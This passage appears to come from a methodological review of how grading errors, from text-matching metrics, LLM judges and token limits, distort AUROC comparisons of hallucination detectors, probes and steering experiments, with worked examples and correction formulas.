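These results are hard to reconcile with length ranking last. The reason may be that Santilli and colleagues asked for a single brief sentence, which leaves less room for rambling answers. In any case, part of the AUROC of a detector that responds to length may come from correctly detecting wrong answers, so researchers can't assume that all of it is an artefact.

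### Choosing the grader that suits a method

Ielanskyi and colleagues also tested how much a researcher could gain by choosing a grader to favour one method. For each method, they searched over graders and their settings for the most favourable result. They then compared how often the method ranked in the top three under those choices and under the averaged judges.

| Method | In the top three, averaged judges | In the top three, most favourable grader |
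|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Probability of the model's top answer | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Answer length | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| EigenScore | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 56.2% | 66.7% |
| TokenSAR | 6.2% | 6.2% |

Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned, on average, to the tokens in its answer. TokenSAR is similar but gives more weight to tokens that matter for the meaning.

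Searching for the best result would raise most of these figures even if the graders differed only by chance, so some increase is expected. But the size of the increase is surprising. Two methods that rarely reached the top three could reach it in almost half of the settings. The figures are coarse, since most are multiples of 1/16, and a single setting can move a method by about six points.

A researcher can also get a different result by accident. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimated that the choice of one LLM judge and its prompt makes a method's AUROC vary with a standard deviation of up to 0.04, or about 0.08 on either side at two standard deviations. The gap between two methods should vary less than this if the same judge grades both, because some of the judge's errors affect both methods equally.

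### Detectors that read internal states

*The Illusion of Progress* tested six detectors on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, labelling the answers first with ROUGE-L and then with GPT-4o-mini. Three of the detectors use the models' internal activations. Unlike a probe, none of the six is trained on labelled answers, so any change in AUROC comes only from the test labels.

EigenScore, the best known of the three, comes from *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The model answers the same question several times, ten in the original paper. For each answer, the method takes the activations at the last token in a middle layer. It then measures how widely these lists of numbers spread out:

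$$E = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \lambda_i,$$

where $K$ is the number of answers and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, which give the amount of spread in each direction. (A small added constant keeps them above zero.) A low score means that the answers have much the same meaning, and a high score suggests that the model is guessing. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, ten identical answers score −2.63. In another, the model gives varied and mostly wrong accounts of where a Canadian highway starts and ends, and the score is −1.05.

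The other two detectors are LogDet, which applies a similar calculation to a single answer, and effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the activations occupy. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC with ROUGE-L labels first, then the AUROC with the judge's labels. The table also includes perplexity and semantic entropy for comparison.

| Model | Detector | NQ-Open | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
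|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | EigenScore | 0.816 → 0.686 | 0.720 → 0.638 | 0.752 → 0.734 |
| Llama | Effective rank | 0.825 → 0.632 | 0.754 → 0.621 | 0.717 → 0.660 |
| Llama | LogDet | 0.511 → 0.515 | 0.521 → 0.536 | 0.604 → 0.509 |
| Llama | Perplexity | 0.709 → 0.700 | 0.703 → 0.687 | 0.733 → 0.789 |
| Llama | Semantic entropy | 0.778 → 0.742 | 0.707 → 0.705 | 0.769 → 0.832 |
| Mistral | EigenScore | 0.873 → 0.669 | 0.803 → 0.648 | 0.775 → 0.652 |
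| Mistral | Effective rank | 0.925 → 0.678 | 0.518 → 0.511 | 0.851 → 0.645 |
| Mistral | LogDet | 0.628 → 0.508 | 0.562 → 0.518 | 0.843 → 0.606 |
| Mistral | Perplexity | 0.852 → 0.584 | 0.516 → 0.500 | 0.843 → 0.627 |
| Mistral | Semantic entropy | 0.836 → 0.729 | 0.784 → 0.701 | 0.726 → 0.707 |

Switching to the judge lowers AUROC in 28 of 36 comparisons across the six detectors and raises it in the other eight. EigenScore and effective rank fall in every comparison. Llama accounts for seven of the rises, including those for perplexity and semantic entropy on TriviaQA. For Llama, length-normalised entropy's AUROC rises on all three datasets, including from 0.521 to 0.605 on NQ-Open.

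The new labels also change which detector looks best. With ROUGE-L labels, EigenScore beats semantic entropy in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, but with the judge's labels it loses in all six. Semantic entropy ranks first among all the detectors in all six combinations with the judge's labels, but in only one with ROUGE-L labels.

Independent grading errors can't explain this. If the errors were independent, switching graders would multiply the distance between AUROC and 0.5 by the same factor for every detector tested on the same answers. For Mistral on NQ-Open, the factor is about 1.5 for semantic entropy, 2.4 for effective rank and 4.2 for perplexity. These differences are too large to be sampling error on 3,610 answers. ROUGE-L is also less accurate than the judge on these answers when both are compared with human grades, so independent errors should have given it lower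 AUROCs, not higher ones.

Length is the most likely cause. Few long answers pass ROUGE-L when the references are this short, so a detector that gives short answers more confidence does well. Effective rank could easily behave this way, because a matrix's rank can't exceed its number of rows, which limits the rank of a short answer if each row is a token.

### How large is the drop?

The most quoted result in *The Illusion of Progress* is that perplexity's AUROC falls by 45.9% when the judge replaces ROUGE-L. That figure is for Mistral on NQ-Open, where AUROC drops from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper divides the difference, 0.268, by the lower value. Dividing by the starting value, as is usual for a fall, gives 31.5%.

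A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, not 0, so neither percentage is a good measure of the loss. Perplexity's AUROC falls from 0.352 above chance to 0.084 above it, which means it loses about three quarters of its apparent ability to detect wrong answers.

The paper's percentages are also inconsistent. Effective rank for Llama falls from an average of 0.765 to 0.638. One table reports this drop as 20.2%, and another, which divides by the ROUGE-L value, reports it as 16.7%.

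The paper reports even larger changes in PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. PR-AUC depends on how many answers the grader marks wrong, so part of the change would happen with any detector. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, a detector that assigned scores at random would have a PR-AUC of about 0.92 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.61 with the judge's labels.

ROUGE-L and the judge agree more often when the answers look like the reference answers. *The Illusion of Progress* repeated the comparison with five examples of short answers in the prompt. The table gives the change in AUROC when the judge replaces ROUGE-L, averaged over the three datasets.

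| Detector | Llama, no examples | Llama, five examples | Mistral, no examples | Mistral, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | −0.077 | −0.014 | −0.161 | −0.066 |
| Effective rank | −0.127 | −0.029 | −0.161 | −0.132 |
| Perplexity | +0.010 | +0.001 | −0.168 | −0.161 |
| Semantic entropy | +0.009 | +0.031 | −0.070 | −0.018 |
| Length-normalised entropy | +0.070 | +0.021 | −0.046 | −0.095 |

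The change is smaller with examples in eight of the ten pairs and larger in the other two, semantic entropy on Llama and length-normalised entropy on Mistral. Short answers therefore reduce the problem but don't remove it. Even with examples, EigenScore's average for both models is higher than semantic entropy's when ROUGE-L provides the labels and lower when the judge does.

### Results that survive a change of grader

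Some published rankings hold up when the grader changes. Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore with three graders: ROUGE-L F1 with a threshold of 0.5, embedding similarity with a threshold of 0.9, and exact match. The table shows EigenScore's AUROC minus that of the best competing method for LLaMA-7B, which is older than the Llama model above.

| Dataset | ROUGE-L F1 | Embedding similarity | Exact match |
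|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | +0.030 | +0.056 | +0.069 |
| SQuAD | +0.048 | +0.066 | +0.070 |
| Natural Questions | +0.012 | +0.025 | +0.043 |
| TriviaQA | −0.011 | −0.009 | −0.010 |

The sign is the same across each row. Exact-match results were similar for a second model, OPT-6.7B. EigenScore led on CoQA and SQuAD, tied for first on Natural Questions and trailed on TriviaQA.

The choice of grader affects the size of a method's lead more than its rank. On CoQA, raising the ROUGE-L threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 increased EigenScore's lead over the next best method sevenfold, from 0.006 to 0.042, but all four methods stayed in the same order.

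These three graders are also poor checks on one another, because each compares the answer's text with a reference and none reliably handles a correct answer in a different form. Chen and colleagues report that EigenScore also beats semantic entropy on CoQA, by 0.058 to 0.131 with ROUGE-L labels and by a similar margin or less with embedding similarity, though they took semantic entropy's figures from another paper. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the comparison reversed when an LLM judge supplied the labels. This doesn't prove the earlier result wrong, since Chen and colleagues made the comparison only on CoQA, which *The Illusion of Progress* doesn't include, and the two papers use different models. Still, agreement between text-matching graders was not enough to predict the result under an LLM judge.

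One of Chen and colleagues' examples shows how an answer's label can depend on the grader. The question is where the body best absorbs iron, the reference is "in the duodenum", and the model answers "in the small intestine". The duodenum is part of the small intestine, so the answer is true but less specific. It shares only the words "in the" with the reference, but that gives it a ROUGE-L F1 of 4/7, or 0.57, enough to pass their threshold. In their case study, Chen and colleagues nevertheless count the answer as a hallucination and credit EigenScore with catching it.

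*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) provides a stronger case of stability on a different task. It studies a system that answers questions by writing database queries, developed by a company that Venkat and Anjali founded. The paper compares two confidence scores, neither of which uses internal activations. The system's original score combines several checks, such as whether the tables in a query exist and whether the numbers in the answer match the data. The new score is based on how many of five sampled answers return the same result, and failed checks can lower it.

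GPT-5.1 answered 1,534 questions from BIRD, a public benchmark, and Venkat and Anjali graded the answers in three ways. The first was the benchmark's own rule, which accepts only results identical to the reference. The other two used different versions of an LLM judge, which were less strict and left out answers they classified as unclear.

| Grader | Answers graded | Graded correct | AUROC, original score | AUROC, new score |
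|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical results | 1,534 | 54.2% | 0.627 | 0.692 |
| LLM judge, first version | 1,515 | 72.9% | 0.624 | 0.730 |
| LLM judge, rebuilt version | 1,441 | 82.6% | 0.631 | 0.756 |

The system's measured accuracy varies by 28 percentage points across graders, but the new score performs better under all of them. Its advantage was 0.106 with the first judge (95% interval 0.077 to 0.134) and 0.124 with the rebuilt one (0.089 to 0.158). Venkat and Anjali developed the new score on these BIRD answers, which may inflate its advantage, but it also performed better on Spider, a second benchmark.

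The two judges graded slightly different sets of answers, so comparing them isn't a perfect re-grading. On the 1,430 answers that both graded, the rebuilt judge changed 114 labels from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, which raised accuracy by 6.7 points. Most of the remaining three points came from dropping 85 answers, the majority of which the first judge had marked wrong.

Smaller differences were less consistent across graders. Venkat and Anjali compared the new score with a simpler one that uses only the agreement between samples. On 983 Spider answers, the simpler score was ahead by 0.025 with the LLM judge's labels and behind by 0.024 with the benchmark's rule. Neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero, so a researcher who used only one grader could easily have reported the wrong score as better.

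A larger reversal occurred when Venkat and Anjali used GPT-5.1 as the detector, asking it how likely each of its own answers was to be right. On Spider, with labels from the LLM judge, GPT-5.4, these estimates had an AUROC of 0.805, above the 0.749 for agreement between samples. With labels from the benchmark's rule, their AUROC fell to 0.605, below the 0.639 for agreement. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 come from the same company, and Venkat and Anjali warn that the models may share tendencies. The benchmark's rule also rejects correct answers that differ only in form, which a model estimating correctness should not score lower. The experiment can't separate these two explanations for the reversal.

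The size of one detector's lead over another matters, but even a large lead can disappear when the grader changes if one detector shares a bias with one of the graders. For Llama on NQ-Open, EigenScore led semantic entropy by 0.038 with ROUGE-L labels but trailed it by 0.056 with the judge's labels. On the same answers, effective rank's lead of 0.116 over perplexity became a deficit of 0.068.

### Tasks with a known correct answer

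On some tasks, a program can check the answers, so researchers can find out which grader is right. Ielanskyi and colleagues used two such tasks. In BigCodeBench, unit tests check the model's code, and in COLLIE, the model has to write text that meets set constraints. They could then compare each approximate grader's ranking of the methods with the ranking from exact labels.

On COLLIE, most graders failed to reproduce the exact ranking. Only the largest LLM judges came close, and only with a prompt adapted to the task. Grading is difficult here because two texts can meet the same constraints and have nothing else in common. A judge that checks whether an answer means the same as the reference therefore rejects many valid answers. An LLM judge whose grades closely match people's on trivia questions can still rank detectors wrongly on another task.

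## How grading error distorts comparisons in interpretability studies

A re-grading experiment marks one set of answers with different graders, but many interpretability studies use one grader to mark two sets and report the difference. The sets might come from a model before and after an intervention, from a small and a large model, or from two datasets. Other studies compare two scores for the same answers, such as a probe's prediction and the model's stated confidence. Grading errors usually shrink the measured difference when they are equally common on both sides, but unequal error rates can create a difference or reverse a real one.

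### One grader, two conditions

Researchers use steering to test whether a direction found by a probe affects what the model does. They add a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model writes, then check whether the answers change. They often report the share of correct answers with steering minus the share without it.

If a share $p$ of the answers is truly right, the share that the grader marks correct is

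$$q = \text{sensitivity} \cdot p + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - p).$$

The first term counts right answers that the grader accepts, and the second counts wrong answers that it accepts. Use 0 for the unsteered condition and 1 for the steered one. If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both, subtracting gives

$$q_1 - q_0 = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1)(p_1 - p_0).$$

With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, the multiplier is 0.85, so a true improvement of 10 points is measured as 8.5 points. Unlike the factor for AUROC, this multiplier doesn't depend on the proportion of correct answers.

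But steering can also change the form of the answers. Suppose it leaves true accuracy at 60% but makes the model stop sooner, so that many correct answers break off just after the key word. A judge that looks for complete answers then rejects more of the correct answers, and its sensitivity falls to 0.80. Measured accuracy falls 9 points, from 61% to 52%, although the model is right just as often.

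The judge could also make the opposite mistake and credit wrong answers that are cut off, perhaps by filling in the missing text from the reference answer. If its specificity falls to 0.75, the measured change is +6 points. The table shows these cases and two others, all starting from a true accuracy of 60%.

| What steering does | True change | Sensitivity after | Specificity after | Measured change |
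|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves accuracy only | +10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | +8.5 |
| Judge rejects more right answers | 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | −9 |
| Judge accepts more wrong answers | 0 | 0.95 | 0.75 | +6 |
| Both judging errors increase | 0 | 0.80 | 0.75 | −3 |
| Improves accuracy, but judge rejects more right answers | +10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | −2 |

A significance test would not detect this, because it only allows for sampling error. With 1,000 answers in each condition, the 9-point drop is about four standard errors from zero, so it would look significant. Ballı's false finding arose similarly, from a token limit that applied to only one of the two sets of items.

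Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out both cases. The paper asks when a company can release a change to an AI product on the strength of automatic grading, without a live experiment on users. Its examples are product changes, but the algebra applies equally to steering. It proves the result for equal error rates and then adds the effect of unequal ones:

$$q_1 - q_0 = \lambda_0 (p_1 - p_0) + \eta_e\, p_1 - \eta_p (1 - p_1).$$

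Here $\lambda_0$ is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 in the original condition, and $\eta_e$ and $\eta_p$ are the changes in sensitivity and specificity. In the steering example, a 0.15 fall in sensitivity contributes −0.15 × 0.60, or −9 points, and a 0.15 fall in specificity contributes 0.15 × 0.40, or +6 points.

Much smaller changes matter if the true effect is small. In Schultzberg's main example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and a product change raises true quality from 63% to 65%. If the judge is just 3 points less sensitive to the new version's outputs, the measured effect is −0.25 points. Most agreement studies couldn't detect such a difference, since a sample of 150 right answers gives an estimate of a 0.90 sensitivity that is only accurate to within about 5 points either way. A researcher who knew only that sensitivity and specificity each differed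 by at most 3 points between versions could conclude that the true effect was between −3.8 and +3.2 points.

Collecting more data makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. Schultzberg calculates that with 1,000 tasks per condition and a true gain of 1.6 points, this 3-point fall in sensitivity produces an apparent loss 58% of the time. If the judge were equally accurate in both conditions, sampling error alone would produce an apparent loss about 27% of the time, assuming independent samples. As the number of tasks grows, the 27% falls towards zero, but the 58% rises towards 100%.

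Self-preference, a language model's tendency to favour its own text, is one documented cause of unequal judging. Steering could have a similar effect if it makes a model's style more or less like the judge's.

### A trained model against its base

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) gives an example of a comparison before and after re-grading. It compares 20 models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the base models they started from. The 20 models were trained with reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. Each model answered each problem eight times.

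Yang divides the change in accuracy into three parts. "Finishing" is the effect of reaching an answer before the token limit, and "reliability" is the effect of being right more often once finished. "Net reach" is the trained model's score on problems that its base model finished and got wrong all eight times, minus the base model's score on problems that the trained model got wrong all eight times.

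Finishing matters because an answer that hits the token limit scores zero. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change, counting both gains and losses. Yang also selected problems on which a trained model finished more often and scored higher at the 4,000-token limit. On these, the trained models averaged 0.68 and the base models 0.44. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the base models scored 0.80. A researcher who used only the shorter limit could easily have mistaken the trained models' ability to finish in time for greater skill at physics.

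The main grader was a strict matcher. Yang had an LLM judge re-grade the physics answers that the matcher had rejected. One of the other two parts held up well.

- On the 16 pairs of models that Yang re-ran for this check, the gain in reliability fell by 0.003 on average, or about 8%. The judge accepted more answers from both the trained and the base models, so most of the correction cancelled out.
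- For the 32-billion-parameter pair, net reach fell from 0.013 to 0.004. On a set of 300 problems, that is a drop from about four problems' worth of extra ability to about one.

Net reach was small, so a correction of less than one percentage point removed most of it. Yang also examined nine problems that the 32B model solved in at least half of its attempts and its base model never solved. On six of them, the answers differed only in form. But grading with the judge did not lower net reach for the 7B models, so answer form doesn't explain every case.

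The 8% may understate the grading error in the reliability gain. Yang drew 40 problems that the base model got right one to four times out of eight and the trained model got right more often. A language model read the solutions and classified those for 12 of the problems as differing only in form or grading. These problems were difficult for the base models, so the share could be lower across all problems.

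The judge also overturned more of the matcher's rejections for larger models: 10% to 17% for models from 4B to 32B, compared with 3% to 6% for the 1.5B and 1.7B models. This difference could distort a comparison of probes across model sizes. Suppose a probe has a true AUROC of 0.85 on both a small and a large model, but 4% of the small model's answers graded incorrect are actually right, as are 15% of the large model's. If those are the only grading errors and they are unrelated to the probe's score, the measured AUROCs are 0.84 and 0.80. A researcher might wrongly conclude that larger models represent correctness less clearly.

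Comparing layers avoids this problem because every layer's probe uses the same answers and labels, but the comparison can still be distorted if one layer contains more information about something that influences the grader. With the grader described earlier, which rejects 40% of long right answers, a probe that ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.70 has a measured AUROC of 0.667. A probe at another layer has a true AUROC of 0.66 but uses length to break ties in favour of short answers. Its measured AUROC is 0.685, so the worse layer looks better.

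### Claims that a model knows more than it says

Some researchers compare a probe with the model's stated confidence and interpret the probe's advantage as knowledge that the model doesn't express. Independent grading errors shrink this advantage. Errors that the probe learned from its training labels increase it, because stated confidence wasn't trained on those labels. The advantage can also shrink if the judge and the model have similar tendencies.

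*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al.) makes the best-known claim of this kind, that a model can encode the right answer internally yet repeatedly generate a wrong one. A researcher can test this by drawing many answers to a question and checking whether a probe picks out a right one that the model rarely gives. A strict grader could make this test misleading. Suppose the reference is "115" and the model usually writes "115 students" but occasionally just "115". The grader marks the usual answer wrong and the rare one right, and a probe trained on its labels learns to score the bare number higher. Choosing answers with the probe then raises measured accuracy, even though the model's usual answer was already correct. This example shows how a gap between the probe's choices and the model's usual answers could arise, but it is not evidence that grading explains the paper's result. Re-grading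 the stored answers with a less strict grader would show how much of the gap depends on the form of the answers.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, study errors that a model repeats. An LLM judge compared each model's main answer with the reference. For every answer it marked wrong, the researchers sampled 15 more answers from the model. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the main answer, and inconsistent otherwise. They built test sets with equal numbers of each kind of error. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA.

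| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.443 | 0.907 |
| Model's own estimate that its answer is true | 0.705 | 0.852 |
| Probe (a small neural network) | 0.851 | 0.957 |
| Probe combined with one on a second model's activations | 0.933 | 0.978 |

The probe beats the model's own estimate on both kinds of error, which fits the idea that activations contain more information than the model's output does. Semantic entropy measures disagreement between answers, so it necessarily fails on self-consistent errors. The probe's drop is harder to interpret. Tan and colleagues take it as a sign that a model's activations alone may not contain enough information to detect these errors.

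Grading errors could produce a similar drop. Models tend to repeat right answers, so a right answer that the judge wrongly rejects is likely to be counted as a self-consistent error. For example, a model might get 700 of 1,000 questions right and repeat itself on 80% of those but on only 20% of the others. If the judge rejects 5% of the right answers and makes no other mistakes, 28 of the 88 apparent self-consistent errors are right answers, compared with 7 of the 247 apparent inconsistent errors. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.90 on both kinds of error would score 0.77 on the self-consistent ones and 0.89 on the inconsistent ones.

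The last row of the table limits how much grading error can explain. If grading errors are independent, even a perfect detector can't reach 0.933 when more than about 13% of the supposed errors are right answers. With 13% mislabelled, a probe that scored 0.957 on inconsistent errors should still score about 0.90 on self-consistent ones, but it scored 0.851. Independent grading errors could therefore account for at most a little over half of the drop. This limit would not hold if the combined probe had learned to predict the judge's mistakes.

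Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, report a different gap, in which a probe can detect an error in the text the model is working from but can't predict whether the model will fail because of it. They wrote arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. Across five model settings, the best probes detected the inserted error with AUROCs from 0.985 to 0.997 but predicted failure with AUROCs of only 0.47 to 0.53.

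The two figures use different labels. The first needs no grader, because the researchers know where they inserted the errors. For the second, a program checks whether the final answer is within 1% of the right number. Grading errors would lower the second figure and widen the gap. But independent errors could reduce a true AUROC of 0.80 to 0.53 only if the program graded little better than chance, which is unlikely when each problem has a single numerical answer.

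Goel and colleagues' definition of failure is a bigger concern. A problem counts as a failure if the model gets it wrong with the inserted error but right without it. As written, the formula puts all other problems with an inserted error into the comparison group, including those the model gets wrong either way. There are many of these, since the standard models solve only 23% to 31% of the clean problems.

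The percentages for Qwen3-4B are consistent with a set of 86 problems, of which the model solved 25 without the error and 24 with it. With this definition, a probe that perfectly separated right final answers from wrong ones would have an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.70. With the model's reasoning mode on, the counts were 11 and 1, and a perfect correctness probe would score about 0.51. The paper's conclusion that its probes are "uninformative about final answer correctness" is therefore too strong. The researchers may have compared only problems the model could solve without the error, which would be a fairer test. But that would leave at most 25 problems for Qwen3-4B, too few to distinguish a weak probe from a useless one.

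Truncation might also have affected the results in reasoning mode. Accuracy on problems with an inserted error fell from 27.9% to 1.2%, while the probe detected the errors as well as before. Responses averaged 89.5 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons before answering. A token limit that stopped the model before it gave an answer could explain both the short responses and the low accuracy. The share of responses that reached the limit would show whether this happened.

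### Errors introduced by construction

Researchers can avoid graders by creating the errors themselves, as Goel and colleagues did. This is a good reply to the concern that their high detection scores come from a grader's mistakes.

Inserted errors are less realistic than a model's own errors and can leave traces in the text that those don't. The five types in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* include adding 1 to the right value, multiplying it by 10 and giving it the wrong unit. A probe that averaged the activations at layer 0 had an AUROC of about 0.91. Layer 0 contains the vectors for the individual tokens before the model has processed them in context, so the words and digits alone reveal many of the errors. No token's vector at layer 0 reflects an earlier error, although Goel and colleagues attribute the 0.91 to tokens that follow the error, after the model has processed it.

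Probes trained on four types of error were also tested on the fifth. At the best layer, AUROCs ranged from 0.916 to 1.00, so the probes were not just recognising features specific to the types they were trained on. They could still have relied on something all inserted errors share, such as an implausible number.

A model's own mistakes may be harder to detect than inserted errors because the model often makes them where it lacks the knowledge to avoid them. The lower scores for self-consistent errors in Tan and colleagues' study fit this explanation. We therefore can't use a probe's high score on inserted errors to judge how well it would detect the model's own.

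Some of the highest published scores come from benchmarks that supply both the right and the wrong answers. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) fed such answers to three models of seven or eight billion parameters and trained probes on the activations at the last token. On HaluEval, linear probes had AUROCs of 0.997 to 0.998. The test split had about 80 answers, which form about 1,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A probe with an AUROC of 0.997 ranked the wrong answer above the right one in about five of those pairs.

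This score is surprisingly high, because about 12% of the labels in Li and colleagues' sample of HaluEval were wrong. If that rate held here and the errors were unrelated to the probe's score, a probe that perfectly separated correct answers from incorrect ones would have an AUROC of about 0.88. A probe could reach 0.997 only by matching the wrong labels too. So either Aiersilan's 400 answers contain far fewer wrong labels, or the probe detects something about how HaluEval's creators produced the answers.

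A probe may be detecting an answer's length rather than its correctness. The correct answers that Ballı used from HaluEval averaged about two words, and language models wrote the wrong ones. If the wrong answers tend to be full sentences, a probe could recognise them by their length or final full stop. Aiersilan reports an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941 for the spread of the last token's attention in the model's first block, before much processing has occurred. Aiersilan's explanation is that attention concentrates on the evidence when it supports the answer, but a difference in the answers' form could have the same effect. Testing a classifier that uses only length would help to separate these explanations.

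Aiersilan's own synthetic dataset controls for length better, because the statements in each pair differ only in the key word, such as "Paris" or "Berlin". Linear probes still scored 0.998 to 1.000 on it. But its 200 true statements are based on only 78 facts, so a random split would almost certainly put some facts in both the training and the test data, and a probe could score well by memorizing them. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers imitate plausible human errors, linear probes scored 0.904 to 0.915.

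The design also affects the comparison between probes and other detectors. EigenScore's AUROC was at most 0.529 on all four datasets. EigenScore depends only on the model's own answers to a question, so it can't distinguish the benchmark's right answer from its wrong one. Aiersilan acknowledges that the low scores reflect this mismatch and not a general weakness of the method.

### Training and testing on one grader's labels

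Salehmohamed and colleagues used a model's own answers, which is more realistic but requires a grader. LLaMA-2-7B answered questions from SQuAD v2, which includes questions that can't be answered from the passage. The paper describes about 15,000 answers, with 10,500 for training and development and 5,000 for testing. Mistral-7B, acting as the grader, supplied the training labels and apparently the test labels too.

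The study compared five probes, all more complex than logistic regression. Their AUROCs on the test set ranged from 0.744 for a network that averages the activations to 0.858 for one that processes each layer's activations and then combines the layers. LLaMA's activations can therefore predict Mistral's verdict on new questions of the same kind, which is useful for anyone who wants to replace the judge with something faster, whether or not the judge is accurate.

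It is less clear how well the probes predict actual correctness. If the judge's errors were independent and multiplied the AUROC's distance from 0.5 by 0.85, a measured AUROC of 0.858 would correspond to a true value of about 0.92. If the probe had learned the judge's biases, the true value could be well below 0.858. Santilli and colleagues' two probes showed that training labels can strongly affect what a probe detects. Without human labels, the test score can't distinguish between these two cases.

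The way the experiment stored activations would make it easy for a probe to learn such habits. The researchers stored activations for 96 tokens per answer and filled the unused positions with zeros, so a probe that reads or averages all 96 positions can detect roughly how long the answer is. If Mistral's verdicts depend on length, which nobody has tested, the probe could use this information to predict them.

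Refusals could provide another shortcut. When the passage doesn't contain the answer, the right response is to say so, and "not enough information" may be easy for a probe to detect. Refusals might also explain why the paper's similarity baselines, which compare each answer with the reference answers, had AUROCs of only 0.41 to 0.42, below chance. Unanswerable questions have no reference answers, so a correct refusal would get a low similarity score even if the judge accepted it.

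The released dataset also includes each answer's similarity-based label, so researchers could test the same probes against a different grader without generating new answers.

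## How to check and correct for grading error

The easiest checks come before any statistics, because no formula can recover an answer that a token limit cut short. Once the answers pass these checks, a researcher can use a sample of human labels to estimate how much grading errors have changed a result. These estimates depend on assumptions about the errors, so a careful researcher also tests whether the result holds when those assumptions fail.

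### Reading the answers first

Ballı found the five-token fault only by reading the generated text. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* bases a protocol on this experience. Before computing any result, the researcher reads 15 to 20 raw outputs in full for every combination of model, language and prompt.

The number comes from a short calculation. If a share $p$ of the outputs is faulty, the number needed to see at least one faulty output with probability $C$ is

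$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1 - C)}{\ln(1 - p)}.$$

To have a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty output, a researcher has to read 7 outputs if half are faulty, 13 if 30% are (the rate Ballı chose as an illustration), 21 if 20% are and 44 if 10% are. The protocol is therefore good at catching a fault that ruins a whole condition, like Ballı's own, and much worse at catching a rare one. A researcher who reads 20 outputs would miss a fault that affects 5% of outputs about a third of the time.

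The researcher then reports the average output length in each condition and two rates of what Ballı calls degeneration. One is the share of outputs identical to the text they were supposed to differ from. The other is the share that begin with a conversational opening or have fewer than three words. If degeneration in a condition rises above single digits, Ballı's rule is to fix or drop that condition before analysing anything. Ballı presents these thresholds as a worked example, not a standard.

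A probe study needs to adapt these checks. A three-word minimum doesn't suit trivia questions, where "Paris" may be a perfect answer. Average length can also hide a problem, because a few very long answers can offset many that broke off early. The full distribution of lengths is more informative, and so is the share of answers that reached the token limit, which most generation software records. Reading the answers graded correct separately from those graded incorrect also helps, because a reader will notice within a few examples if cut-off answers make up most of the incorrect class.

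In the repair, Ballı limited generation to 300 tokens and judging to 5, and cached the new outputs separately from the old ones so that the program couldn't reuse a truncated answer. A five-token limit is safe only if the judge answers immediately, so Ballı had to switch off Gemini's hidden reasoning, which would otherwise have used up the limit without warning.

None of this shows whether the judge is accurate, since even a biased judge can be given good answers to grade. Ballı also acknowledges not applying the protocol to HaluEval, the English benchmark in the same study.

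### Keeping unfinished answers separate

Answers that were cut off or that the parser couldn't read should have their own category, because marking them incorrect is a guess. The researcher can then report the probe's accuracy three ways: with these answers excluded, with all of them counted as wrong, and with all of them counted as right.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows how much missing replies can affect measured accuracy. The study asked models 8,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and required replies in a fixed format. Claude Sonnet 5 gave usable replies to 7,561 questions and was right on 87.3% of those. If the other 439 all count as wrong, its accuracy is 82.5%, and if they all count as right, it is 88.0%. The true figure must lie between these limits, whatever caused the missing replies.

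Excluding unfinished answers also skews the sample, because they tend to come from questions that call for long answers. But it is an effective way to test whether a probe relies on detecting truncation. In the earlier example of a probe that detected only truncation, the AUROC was 0.80 with the cut-off answers labelled incorrect and would be 0.50 without them.

### Correcting an accuracy figure

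Suppose an LLM judge marks 61% of a model's answers correct. If the researcher knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, simple algebra gives the true share:

$$p = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1},$$

where $q$ is the share that the judge marks correct. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, the result is 0.51/0.85, or 60%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

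A researcher doesn't know the two rates exactly and has to estimate them from answers that people have labelled. Choi and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected figure:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}) \approx \frac{1}{\Delta^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{M} + \frac{p^2 s(1-s)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-p)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0}\right].$$

Here $M$ is the number of answers the judge graded, $s$ is the judge's sensitivity, $f$ is its false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) and $\Delta$ is $s - f$. People labelled $n_1$ right answers and $n_0$ wrong ones. The first term in the brackets shrinks as the judge grades more answers, but the other two shrink only with more human labels. Dividing by $\Delta^2$ makes every term larger when the judge is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

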